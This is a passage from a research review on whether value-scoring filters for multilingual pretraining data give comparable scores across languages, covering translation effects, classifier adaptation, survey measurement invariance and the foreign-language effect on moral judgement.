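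Much of the data for this test already exists for educational value. Ali and colleagues had people rate 511 English pages, machine-translated the pages into 35 languages and published them with the ratings. They mainly tested how well scorers rank pages within each language, using a rank correlation, which stays the same if every score in a language shifts by the same amount. Running a scorer on the same pages would make it possible to estimate a slope and offset for each language relative to English, but only for translations out of English.

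### When the language label is wrong

Quotas and linking both require the developer to know a page's language. If a page is labelled with the wrong language, linking applies that language's correction to it, and under quotas it is ranked against that language's pages.

This is a serious problem for smaller languages. When Penedo and colleagues first filtered pages labelled Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers, they were left with 2 terabytes of text, mostly English and German. One cause was that their list of common Dagbani words included English words, because smaller Wikipedias often contain untranslated English articles. Filtering with a cleaned list removed more than 99% of the text.

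The team then asked native speakers to check samples of pages labelled as three other languages, before and after a filter that looked for distinctive words.

| Label | In the right language before filtering | In the right language after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% |

A quota for "Moroccan Arabic" would therefore select almost entirely from pages in other languages. Even if native speakers wrote perfect translated pairs for Moroccan Arabic, the correction based on them would be applied mostly to those pages.

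Mixed-language text causes a different problem, because the page has no single correct label. For example, a forum post that is half Korean and half English might score 3.2. If the correction for Korean is −0.4, the post fails a cut-off of 3.0 when the software labels it Korean and passes when the software labels it English, so one extra English sentence could change the result. The right correction may not lie between the Korean and English ones, since a scorer might respond to the mixture itself. A developer could test this by comparing the scores of mixed posts with those of their single-language versions. The language identifier may also give mixed posts low confidence scores, and an earlier filter could then remove them before their values are scored.

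### What the trained model might learn

Drift directly affects how much text is kept in each language. If each language starts with 100 billion tokens and pages have the same average length, the cut-off of 3.0 in the first table leaves 10.6 billion in English, 22.7 billion in the generously scored language and 4.0 billion in the harshly scored one. A developer can restore the balance by repeating text, but matching English would take 2.6 passes over the smallest set, and the model would still train on fewer different pages.

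Drift also changes which pages the model is trained on. The generously scored language contributes more text, but that text is weaker on average, while the harshly scored language contributes a small amount of very strong text. On the English scale, passing pages average 3.4 in English, 3.1 in the generously scored language and 3.7 in the harshly scored one. These figures follow from the invented scores, and no study has measured how such a difference affects a model's values.

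The mix of topics could shift as well. Idahl and colleagues cite an analysis of FineWeb-Edu which found that selecting English pages for educational value favoured history and science over entertainment, business and travel. A values filter might also favour some topics, and drift would make that preference stronger in some languages than in others.

A shared cut-off is especially risky for small languages because they have so few kinds of text. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The safety scale of Maini and colleagues gives a 2 for mentioning religious belief. A filter that kept only pages scoring 0 or 1 could therefore remove most of the text in some of these languages, even if the scores did not drift between languages.

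Whether the effects stay within one language depends on how much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others. Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues at DatologyAI, which sells data curation, measured this for knowledge and reading in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026). They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Improving only the English half raised test scores in the other language in 12 of the 13 cases, by 3.9% on average. Improving both halves raised the other language's scores by 16.9%. Improving the other language also raised English scores, by 1.2%.

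Better English text helped languages similar to English more than others. The average gain was 8.6% for languages such as Spanish, French and German, and 3.9% for languages such as Hindi and Arabic. The improvements included rewriting text as well as filtering it, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a cut-off.

Messmer and colleagues found a related effect when they compared a model trained on five languages with one trained only on French. Both saw the same amount of French. The five-language model did slightly better in French when the training text was filtered and slightly worse when it was unfiltered. The pattern held in the other languages except Chinese, but the team trained only one model for each setting, so small differences could be chance.

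Both studies tested whether models answered questions correctly, not what values they had. If values transfer in a similar way, well-chosen English text might partly make up for bad filtering in another language, though less so for Korean than for Spanish. The effects of a filtering mistake in a language with a lot of text could also spread to other languages. If values transfer less than knowledge does, the same model might act on different values depending on the user's language.

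An experiment could test this by training three bilingual models that differ only in whether their text was selected with a global cut-off, a per-language quota or linked scores. Each model would then be given the same dilemmas in both languages. Training one of Messmer and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models on 119 billion tokens took about 1,100 H100 hours, so training three would take about 3,300. Models that small may not handle moral dilemmas well enough to show a difference. Tice and colleagues used models nearly seven times as large for their tests of misaligned choices.

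## Scoring other languages through English

A developer can apply the rubric only to English text instead of adjusting scores afterward with quotas or linking. This can be done by translating every page, or by translating a small sample and training a multilingual classifier on the scores of the translations. The second method requires about a thousandth as much translation, but the classifier reads pages in their original languages, so language can affect the scores again.

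### Training a classifier on English scores

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, by Sabolčec and colleagues at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, applies the classifier method to text quality in four steps:

1. Take a random 0.1% of the FineWeb2 pages in the 100 languages with the most text, about 5 million pages, and translate them into English with Qwen3-32B, an open model.
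2. Score the translations with two existing English classifiers. One rates educational value from 0 to 5, and the other, DCLM, estimates the probability that a page resembles instruction-style text.
3. Turn each page, in its original language, into an embedding. The multilingual model that does this stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the English score from the embedding. About 1 million English pages join the 5 million others.

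The team trained a separate network with two hidden layers for each English classifier. Scoring a new Korean page then takes one embedding and one pass through a network. One of the embedding models, mmBERT, covers more than 1,800 combinations of language and script, so the network can also score pages in languages missing from its training data.

Training minimises the absolute difference between the predicted score and the English score (on a log-odds scale for DCLM), so the best prediction is the median English score of similar pages. If the translator garbles 5 pages in every 100, the median hardly changes. But if the translator softens most insults, the median reflects the softened versions, and the network learns to score the original insults as mild.

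### Equal benchmarks, unequal scores

Sabolčec and colleagues tested the classifiers by training language models on the top 10% of pages in each language. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| How the team selected text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 38.5% | 44.0% | 52.9% |
| Multilingual classifier without translation | 41.2% | 45.1% | 53.4% |
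| Adapted educational classifier | 41.4% | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| Adapted DCLM classifier | 40.9% | 45.3% | 53.4% |

The classifier in the second row comes from *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, which pools examples of good text from many languages. The adapted classifiers match it without such examples. Only the smallest models trained on the selected text from the start. The largest had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and then trained on 63 billion more, less than 1% of the total, so we should expect small differences.

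The team also checked whether using English scores reduced the models' regional knowledge. Small models trained on a single language (Chinese, Japanese, French or Portuguese) averaged 36.0% on regional exam questions with the adapted educational classifier and 35.3% with the classifier that uses no translation. On questions about everyday culture around the world, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 61.6% and 61.4% with these classifiers, respectively. With a version of the educational classifier trained only on English pages, the score was slightly lower, at 59.3%.

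Results for single countries are too noisy to interpret. The adapted classifier was ahead by 3 points on China and behind by about 7.5 on Japan, but the percentages are consistent with only 59 questions about China and 53 about Japan. These tests also measure what a model knows about a culture, and a model could know Korean holidays well even if the filter had removed most Korean pages that praise deference to parents.

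These benchmarks cannot show whether scores mean the same thing in different languages. The team kept the same top-scoring share of documents in each language, so shifting every score in one language by the same amount would not change the selection. The study's results show that models can do well on benchmarks even when scores are unequal across languages. One version of the educational classifier was trained on English and five other languages, and another on all 100. The model trained on the first version's selection averaged 41.2%, compared with 41.4% for the second, although 15 of the 20 non-English languages in the first model's training text were new to its classifier. Yet the classifiers gave lower scores in languages missing from their training.

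The team had a language model write encyclopedia articles in eight languages, including Danish, Kazakh, Assamese and Basque, and compared the classifier's scores for them with its scores for ordinary web pages. In languages the classifier had trained on, scores were similar across languages. In the others, articles still scored higher than web pages, but the scores were lower overall. The articles were not translations of one another, so some may really have been worse. But quality can't be the whole explanation, because results for the same articles improved as the team added languages to the training data.

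For languages beyond the top 100, the team compared the classifier's scores with those of three language-model judges. The correlations were positive except for one judge in each of two languages, but correlations don't measure whether the scores were too high or too low overall.

### Why an unfamiliar language can lower or raise a score

Large judges and reward models have the opposite tendency. As Zhou and colleagues found, they mostly give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. A possible explanation is that every scorer falls back on a default when it understands a text poorly:

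score = understanding × informed score + (1 − understanding) × default

Understanding runs from 0 to 1, and the informed score is the one the text would get if the scorer understood it fully. Under this formula, weaker understanding lowers the loading and moves the intercept towards the default. The direction of the drift depends on whether the text deserves more or less than the default. In these invented examples, understanding is 0.5:

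| Text and scorer | Default | Informed score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good article, educational classifier | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Poor answer, prompted judge | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Hateful page, harm classifier (5 is worst) | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The small network's default is probably low, because most web pages have little educational value and its training rewards predicting the median. A prompted judge has no such training on web pages, and its default may be closer to the favourable marks it gives most answers. A high default would raise the scores of poor answers in languages the judge understands less well.

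Reward models need a different explanation. Most learn from pairs of answers to the same question, usually in one language, and only the difference between the two scores matters in training, so nothing fixes the level of Hindi scores relative to English ones. This could produce a shift, but it doesn't explain why the shift favours Hindi. The account also predicts that poor pages should score too high in languages the small network hasn't learned.

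The third row of the table matters most for values. Sabolčec and colleagues suggest extending their method to toxicity, but haven't tested it on toxicity or values. When a network gives educational scores that are too low in unfamiliar languages, the filter rejects good pages. If a network trained on harm scores also scored those languages too low, hateful pages would pass the filter.

### Training translations to score alike

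In *MuRating*, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on comparisons between languages, which most reward models' training data lacks. Four English quality scorers rated 300,000 pairs of English texts, and the training label was the share of scorers that rated each text higher. The team then used GPT-4o to translate texts into 17 languages and built three kinds of pairs from them.

| Pair | Number | What the classifier learns |
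|---|---|---|
| Two texts in the same language | 150,000 | To keep the English preference |
| Two texts in different languages | 150,000 | To keep the English preference |
| One text in two languages | 75,000 | To score both versions equally |

For one text in two languages, the training penalty is:

penalty = −log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

Here d is the difference between the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. The penalty is smallest when d is zero. A difference of 2 adds 0.87 to it, while a difference of 0.4 adds only 0.04, so training works much harder against large gaps than small ones. (These scores have no fixed scale, so 0.4 here doesn't mean 0.4 points on a rubric.)

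On 10,000 parallel documents, the classifier trained with these cross-language pairs gave translations more similar scores than one trained without the pairs. The slope relating scores in one language to scores in another was also closer to one. This is good evidence that training can reduce drift in a document scorer. However, all the non-English training text was translated, so the improvement may be smaller for pages that people wrote in Korean.

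Training a classifier to give a document and its translation the same score is riskier for values than for educational quality. If the translator turns "stubborn old goat" into "stubborn old woman", the classifier is trained to score both the same. Over many such pairs, it would learn to ignore the insult. It would then pass a test on translated pairs because it had stopped detecting what the translator removed.

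Chen and colleagues also compared two directions of translation by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on the selected pages. The benchmark average was 51.0 when they rated English texts and then translated them into other languages, and 50.0 when they translated texts from other languages into English before rating them. The average was 49.2 when GPT-4o rated the original texts directly, but that version used one scorer instead of four, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

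The team credits the one-point advantage to the variety of English web text. Translating into English, as Sabolčec and colleagues did, seems better for values, because the classifier then trains on pages that native speakers wrote, including pages on subjects that rarely appear in English. The *MuRating* translation prompt, unlike the EPFL one, asked for natural text with correct grammar, which could make the wording of an angry post more polished.

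Professional translators rated 50 *MuRating* translations in each language. Most languages averaged above 4 out of 5, but Japanese and Thai averaged lower, though still above 3.5. A 3 on this scale means significant errors, such as omissions or mistranslated key terms.

The team then retrained the classifier on translations from a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, and the new scores had a correlation of about 0.98 with the old ones. Changing the translator hardly affected how pages ranked for educational value, but the ranking would also stay the same if a translator softened every text equally. Chen and colleagues add that their classifier is weak on stories and creative writing, which might contain much of the material a values rubric would score.

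### Scoring the original or its translation

Two studies gave a judge both the original text and an English translation. In *MegaWika 2*, GPT-4o judged whether a page saved from a Wikipedia citation contained the intended source or something useless, such as an error message. It rated pages on several scales, and the team calculated the correlation between its ratings and human ones.

| Scale | Original text | English translation |
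|---|---|---|
| 5 levels | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 100 points, grouped into 5 levels | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 3 levels | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 100 points, grouped into 3 levels | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Neither the originals nor the English translations consistently give better scores. The human raters saw an English translation beside each original, which may have brought their ratings closer to GPT-4o's ratings of translations. The sample of 200 pages in 50 languages is too small to support conclusions about any single language. Contempt or deference can also be harder to recognise across languages than an error message, because it may depend on a single word. The team decided to score the originals, mainly to save time and avoid translation errors.

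*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* used a rubric that comes closer to measuring values. Eleven language models responded to scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and a GPT-4.1 judge rated how strongly each response supported the restriction, from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The judge saw only English translations of the responses in other languages. To check this choice, the team had a different judge, Gemma 3 27B, rate both the originals and the translations.

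The two sets of ratings differed mainly in Zulu, the language with the least training data. Zulu responses seemed to support the restrictions more when they were rated in English translation, and more of them got extreme ratings. The study suggests that translation may have lost information. This is plausible because a 4 on the scale means endorsing the restriction under certain conditions. If the translation leaves out a condition such as "only until the flood is over", a response that should get a 4 would get a 5.

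But Gemma could also have misread the Zulu originals and given them cautious middle ratings, in which case the English ratings would be more accurate. Zulu speakers would have to rate the responses to settle this. Either way, a developer who changed only the language the judge read would have found a different level of support for the restrictions in the Zulu responses.

A good average can also hide serious errors in individual texts. When the same study translated its scenarios into Russian and back, their average similarity to the originals was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is identical, but one scenario scored only 0.14.

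### How translation errors become part of the score

Translating every page into English has two advantages. One scorer applies one rubric in one language, so the scorer's response to Korean can't cause drift. The developer also doesn't need to know a page's language before scoring it, which matters because wrong language labels can change how many texts pass a threshold. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi text inside English sentences, language-detection software labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. With separate thresholds for the two languages, the share that passed rose from the intended 50% to 75%.

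Scoring documents through English makes the translator part of the scorer. Its mistakes affect the scores of individual pages, and consistent patterns in how it translates a language affect all the scores in that language. Moral content often survives translation well enough for a classifier to find it, as *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* found for Polish, but the score can still change. Translation into English can also erase the difference between deferential and plain Korean, so honorifics no longer affect the score even if the developer wanted them to.

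*Translate, then Detect* reports that Llama 3.1-8B refused to translate some toxic texts. Because a refusal is a polite English sentence, an English scorer would probably rate it as harmless, and the most hateful pages would pass. The EPFL method would also use these ratings as training labels. If the translator refused more than half the pages containing a certain kind of abuse, the median label for those pages would be "harmless", and the network would learn to pass them.

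Training Llama further on translation reduced its refusals in every language, and annotators found no refusals in the cases they checked. But it could make toxicity detection worse in languages with little data. Translating first also helped less in those languages when compared with using a multilingual classifier. When a classifier had been trained on posts from the same source as the test, translating first did better in only three of seven languages, so it is still worth collecting labelled examples in the original language.

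Translated pairs are also a weaker test of a system that translates every page into English before scoring it. Suppose a developer translates an English page into Korean and gives both versions to the system. The system translates the Korean back into English, so the test only compares the original page with its round-trip translation, and it can miss bad translations. A better test starts with pages that Koreans wrote and compares the system's scores with those of bilingual readers. Ordinary translated pairs can still test a classifier that reads Korean directly, because it doesn't translate the page back into English.

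The choice between the two methods usually depends on cost. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for an H100 processor, translating the EPFL sample would cost about $2,250, and translating the whole collection about $2.25 million. Commercial models can cost much more per text. Chen and colleagues spent $18,720 on GPT-4o translations of 600,000 pairs, about 1.6 cents a text, compared with about 0.05 cents a page for the EPFL sample.

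A developer could combine the methods by scoring every page with the multilingual classifier, then translating only the pages near the cut-off, where small errors have the most effect, and rescoring them with the English scorer. If these pages were 2% of the collection (an invented share), translating them would cost about $45,000. This would miss any page that the classifier had placed far on the wrong side of the cut-off, as it might in a language missing from its training, so the developer should also translate a random sample of the remaining pages in each language.

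## Whether a value score ought to be the same in every language

Linking scores, translating pages into English and training a classifier to rate translations alike all treat score drift as an error. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A good translation says the same thing as the original.
2. Texts that say the same thing have the same value content.
3. A value score should depend only on value content.

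If all three premises hold, any drift that remains after averaging out random noise is the scorer's error. The third just restates measurement invariance. The other two are open to objections, which affect how much drift a developer should try to remove.

### When the translation says something different

Some words have no close equivalent in another language. Koreans praise a son as a *hyoja* if he honours his parents and looks after them. An English translator might write "devoted son", which keeps the affection but loses the deference, or "dutiful son", which keeps the deference but loses most of the affection. A scorer would be right to give the Korean page more points for respect for authority than the "devoted son" version, because the English page expresses less of that respect.

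Local convention can also affect what a sentence does. When a customer asks the price, a shopkeeper in Tehran may first say *ghabel nadare*, roughly "it isn't worthy of you". Both know that the customer will insist on paying. In a literal translation, the shopkeeper seems to offer the goods for free and then takes the money, so a scorer might give the page a lower score for honesty. Translating the phrase as "oh, please" avoids that problem but loses most of the courtesy.

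The first premise is false in such cases, but it may still hold for most pages. A developer can ask bilingual raters to mark the pairs whose meaning changed in translation, then report the drift with and without those pairs. Dropping them altogether would be a mistake, because pages full of local expressions may be where testing the scorer matters most.

### One sentence, two kinds of reader

Every word in the invented sentence "When my father had decided, I bowed my head and thanked him" has a Korean counterpart. Some Korean readers would see a well-brought-up son, while some American readers would see a man who can't stand up for himself. If both groups are right about their own society, the sentence is respectful in one and servile in the other, and the second premise is false even though the translation is perfect.

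One reply is that the rubric can specify a reader. If it tells the scorer to judge a text as the writer's own audience would understand it, both versions should get the same score, because translation doesn't change who that audience was. Naming one fixed reader for all texts would have the same effect. The problem arises when the rubric doesn't specify a reader, and the scorer applies Korean conventions to the Korean version and American ones to the English.

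This answers the objection, but it is harder in practice. Few web pages state their audience, and an English page might come from Lagos, Delhi or Leeds. The scorer also has to know how that audience would react. A model is pretrained on the page without the rubric, so what it learns from the bowed head may depend on the other text in that language in its training data, though nobody seems to have measured this.

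### Translation invariance and cultural parity

*Translation invariance* means that a text and its faithful translation get the same score. *Cultural parity* means that equally good texts from different societies, each written by and for people in that society, get the same score. The two are easy to confuse, but translated pairs test only translation invariance.

Here is an invented post, originally in Korean:

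> When Father died, Mr Park put 100,000 won in the envelope, though everyone knew he had lost his job. Mother wrote the amount in the ledger. This spring his own mother died. I looked up the page, gave the same amount, and stayed until the last bus, straightening the guests' shoes.

Korean families commonly record the condolence money they receive and later give a similar sum in return. The sentences are easy to translate, but few English speakers would write such a post about their own lives. The nearest American equivalent might be a post about neighbours who brought casseroles after a funeral, and for whom the writer later cooked. Suppose that readers who know both societies well consider the two posts equally good, and that two scorers rate them as follows (all scores invented):

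| Text | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger post, original Korean | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Ledger post, English translation | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Casserole post, original English | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Casserole post, Korean translation | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Scorer A has no drift, so it passes any test with translated pairs. But it scores the Korean post one point lower than the American one, perhaps because it classes the ledger as bookkeeping and doesn't detect the kindness. Scorer B scores each text by the conventions of its language. It scores the two originals alike but fails the test with translated pairs.

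A developer could easily misread scorer B. If all the pairs were Korean pages translated into English, the Korean versions would score a point higher, and subtracting that point from every Korean score would penalise the ledger post just for being in Korean. If the developer translated in both directions, the estimated language effect would be zero, but it would look as if translation itself lowered scores by a point. To check whether it does, the developer could add pages on subjects that differ little between the societies, such as a lost dog. A scorer that penalises translated wording would give those translations lower scores too.

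Cultural parity is harder to test because someone has to decide which texts are equally good. Separate panels of Korean and American readers could rate their own society's pages, but their scales might not match, which is the same problem the scorers have. People who have lived in both societies could compare pages directly, but they might still disagree, because some would think it wrong to keep accounts of kindness at all. Cultural parity is therefore partly an ethical claim, which data on score drift cannot establish.

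Anthropologists and psychologists call a description *etic* if it applies the same categories to every culture from outside, and *emic* if it uses the categories of the people it describes. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms in the 1950s from "phonetic" and "phonemic". A single values rubric for all languages is etic. A criterion about repaying what one's family owes, written by Koreans for Korean pages, would be emic. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, warns that a concept from one culture becomes a norm for the others if researchers carry it over without testing it. The same could happen with a rubric drafted in California. Adding emic criteria would help with pages like the ledger post, but scores based on different criteria can't share a global cut-off without an argument that they are comparable.

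### A dispute among survey researchers

Survey researchers disagree about how much failed invariance matters. They compare countries on indices of values, each built from several questions, and these indices often fail tests of invariance. Rudnev tried to test an index of self-expression values and found so much non-invariance that his statistical models never reached a solution.

The political scientists Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, argued that an index's validity depends on its links with other things, not on whether its questions go together in the same way everywhere. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars often reject an index for lacking internal coherence even though it has strong "external linkages" with the things it should predict.

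Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, added that much non-invariance comes from arithmetic. When a country's average is near either end of the answer scale, answers have little room to vary. Suppose half the people in one country agree with each of two statements. The correlation between their answers can be anything up to 1. If, in another country, half agree with one statement and 95% with the other, the correlation can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone understands both statements perfectly. The questions will then seem to work differently in the two countries for reasons unrelated to culture.

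Two groups of critics replied. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, pointed out that statistical models for ordered answers can account for the ends of a scale. They also argued that checking an index against other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, accepted that researchers can misuse invariance tests, but showed that an index can have all the expected correlations and still be biased. For example, if people in some countries tend to agree with any statement, their scores rise on two unrelated scales, which makes the scales correlate. Welzel's side responded in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof of the point about arithmetic.

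*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) compared simple country averages with scores adjusted for non-invariance, using answers to questions about trust from 546,954 people in 39 European Social Survey countries. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.98 to 0.999, though the simple averages made the results look more certain than they were. Bratt notes that a correlation this high can hide a large error for one or two countries. The paper also argues that passing an invariance test doesn't prove that scores are equivalent. Its test case is the pandemic round of the survey, when nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with online forms, which probably lowered the trust people reported.

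Welzel's argument about arithmetic is a good reason to be careful when comparing unrelated pages. If almost every page in one language scores 0 for abusive language, that criterion can hardly correlate with anything in that language. Translated pairs mostly avoid the problem, because both languages have the same pages.

The defence of simple averages helps a filter much less. Averaging over thousands of people cancels random errors, but a filter decides on one page at a time, and averaging doesn't remove a constant shift. External linkages could still be useful. A developer could train models on the high-scoring pages in each language and test whether the models' behaviour improves, although Meuleman and colleagues would object that the behaviour tests must themselves be comparable.

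*Don't let MI be misunderstood* takes a middle position, arguing that non-invariance needs a causal explanation but doesn't rule out further analysis. That seems the best approach for value scores too, because a developer who knows what makes scores differ between languages can decide whether the scorer should respond to that cause.

### Moral questionnaires across countries

Questionnaires based on moral foundations theory are a useful precedent, because a values rubric might well borrow the theory's categories. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements about the theory's five concerns, and the results across countries are mixed. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* tested the short questionnaire in 30 societies. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) It found support for five separate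 concerns, but the loadings differed between WEIRD and other cultures. By the usual rules, that means researchers shouldn't compare the societies' average scores.

The same short questionnaire did worse among students in 27 countries. The five-factor model produced impossible results, such as correlations above 1 between concerns, in all nine countries where researchers first tried it. Such results usually mean that the answers don't separate as many concerns as the theory describes. A longer questionnaire or larger samples might have separated them better.

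Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, have since developed a new version, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The difficulty also arises outside moral foundations. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* examined a short scale of belief in good and evil as real forces, and found only marginal support for its invariance in exact tests.

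These results concern what people endorse, so a scorer could still recognise respect for authority equally well in Korean and English. But they make cultural parity harder to achieve. If obeying one's parents and obeying the police belong together in one society and not in another, a single authority score will summarise pages from the two societies differently. Authority also lost slightly more than the other concerns in the Polish translation study, though translation errors may explain that.

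### Moral judgement in a foreign language

There is evidence that people judge moral questions differently in a foreign language, which complicates using human raters as the standard for whether a translation has changed a page's values. Most of this evidence comes from dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Some are "personal", meaning the participant must do the harm directly, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, while others are "impersonal" and only require pulling a switch. People tend to accept the sacrifice more often when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

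*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 effect sizes from 9,672 participants. Each effect size is expressed as g, which is roughly the difference between the two language groups in standard deviations.

| Type of judgement | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| All types | 0.23 |
| Personal dilemmas | 0.32 |
| Impersonal dilemmas | 0.11 (not reliable) |
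| Everyday moral evaluation | 0.12 (not reliable) |

For impersonal dilemmas, the effect was 0.27 when participants answered on a multi-point scale and 0.05 when they answered yes or no. A rubric scored from 0 to 5 resembles the multi-point scale. If raters' scores for the same page had a standard deviation of 0.8 points (an invented figure), effects of 0.12 to 0.32 would shift the scores by about 0.1 to 0.26 points, which is as large as many of the drifts a developer would want to detect.

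The effect may be smaller than these averages suggest. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, ran two preregistered studies and got inconsistent results. In Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, 150 native English speakers answered 24 dilemmas in English or Spanish. They accepted the sacrifice about equally often in both languages (odds ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.70 to 1.38), and a second study with 121 people found no effect on moral inclinations either. The first study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.64, the estimate Hu and colleagues took from an earlier meta-analysis. They list other null, mixed and reversed results, and suspect that journals have favoured positive ones.

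Researchers also disagree about who is affected. The earlier meta-analysis, *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), found a weaker effect among people who read the foreign language well. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi and Russo, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference but the similarity of the two languages did. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, concludes that proficiency matters for personal dilemmas but rarely for impersonal ones. A developer therefore can't assume that hiring fluent raters removes the effect.

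### What this means for bilingual raters

Studies of everyday conduct are more relevant to scoring web pages than studies that ask about pushing a man off a bridge. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) reviews studies in which people judged crimes and breaches of social norms less harshly in a foreign language. In one of them, people found harmful lies more acceptable and kind lies less acceptable than they did in their native language. A constant shift would move both ratings in the same direction, so this pattern looks more like a lower loading, which moves ratings of good and bad conduct towards the middle of the scale.

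The same review describes a design that developers could borrow. Researchers gave dilemmas in Spanish and English to Spanish speakers who had learned English and to English speakers who had learned Spanish. This let them separate the effect of using a foreign language from the effect of the particular language. For value scores, half the raters would be native Korean speakers and half native English speakers, and each would be randomly assigned the Korean or English version of a page.

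Suppose Korean raters score the Korean versions 0.25 points higher than the English ones, and native English speakers score the Korean versions 0.05 points higher (invented figures). If reading in one's native language raises scores by the same amount in both groups, the average, 0.15, is the difference between the versions, and half the gap between the groups, 0.10, is the effect of reading in one's native language. A developer who hired only Koreans with good English would have estimated the difference between versions at 0.25 instead of 0.15.

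Foreign-language ratings may also be noisier. In the first study by Hu and colleagues, people answering in Spanish took longer, felt less sure, and had more than twice the odds of reversing their first answer.

The foreign-language effect concerns people's own moral judgements, whereas raters using a rubric judge what a text treats as right. A rater can find queue-jumping forgivable and still see that the writer condemns it. The effect on rubric scores could therefore be much smaller, especially if the criteria are purely descriptive. Bilingual raters are still the best available check on whether a translation preserves value content, but they are less suited to judging cultural parity, because people who know two societies well may not read a text as typical members of either would.

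### A model's own morals and its scores

Language models, like people, can give different moral judgements in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* had 13 open models judge whether actions were permissible in six languages. On one set of dilemmas, the correct answer in each language was the majority view of annotators who had answered in that language. The models' F1 scores were:

| Language | F1 |
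|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The labels were native to each language, so translation is unlikely to be the main reason the models did better in English. Even on a benchmark of Chinese origin, labeled by Chinese annotators, the models did slightly better in English than in Chinese, and best in Russian. Some of the gap could still come from how much the annotators agreed with each other, since a majority view is harder to predict when opinion is divided.

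The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. In the best-performing model's explanations, weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were more common. Moral values related to the models' choices differently across languages, but these differences rarely matched the values of the corresponding communities. For example, how much a community's annotators cared about preventing harm didn't reliably predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

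These results bear on scorer B in the earlier table, which judged each text by local conventions. The models' judgements changed with language but did not move reliably towards those of native speakers. This suggests that if Hindi pages score differently from their English translations, cultural sensitivity is not the reason. It is safer to treat the difference as error until native readers confirm that it is in the right direction.

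That inference needs some caution because these models were giving their own moral judgments, not scoring texts. For the invented page about the ageing parent, a model could be asked whether the son was right to hide his mother's keys, or whether the text treats hiding them as right. Its answer to the first question might change between Korean and English even if it answers the second correctly in both. The model's own judgment is more likely to affect its score when a criterion is evaluative, such as "the text expresses good values", than when the criterion is only about what the text treats as right. A developer could check for this by asking the scorer both questions about the same translated pairs. If its scores change mainly on the pages where its own judgment changes, that judgment is probably affecting the scores.
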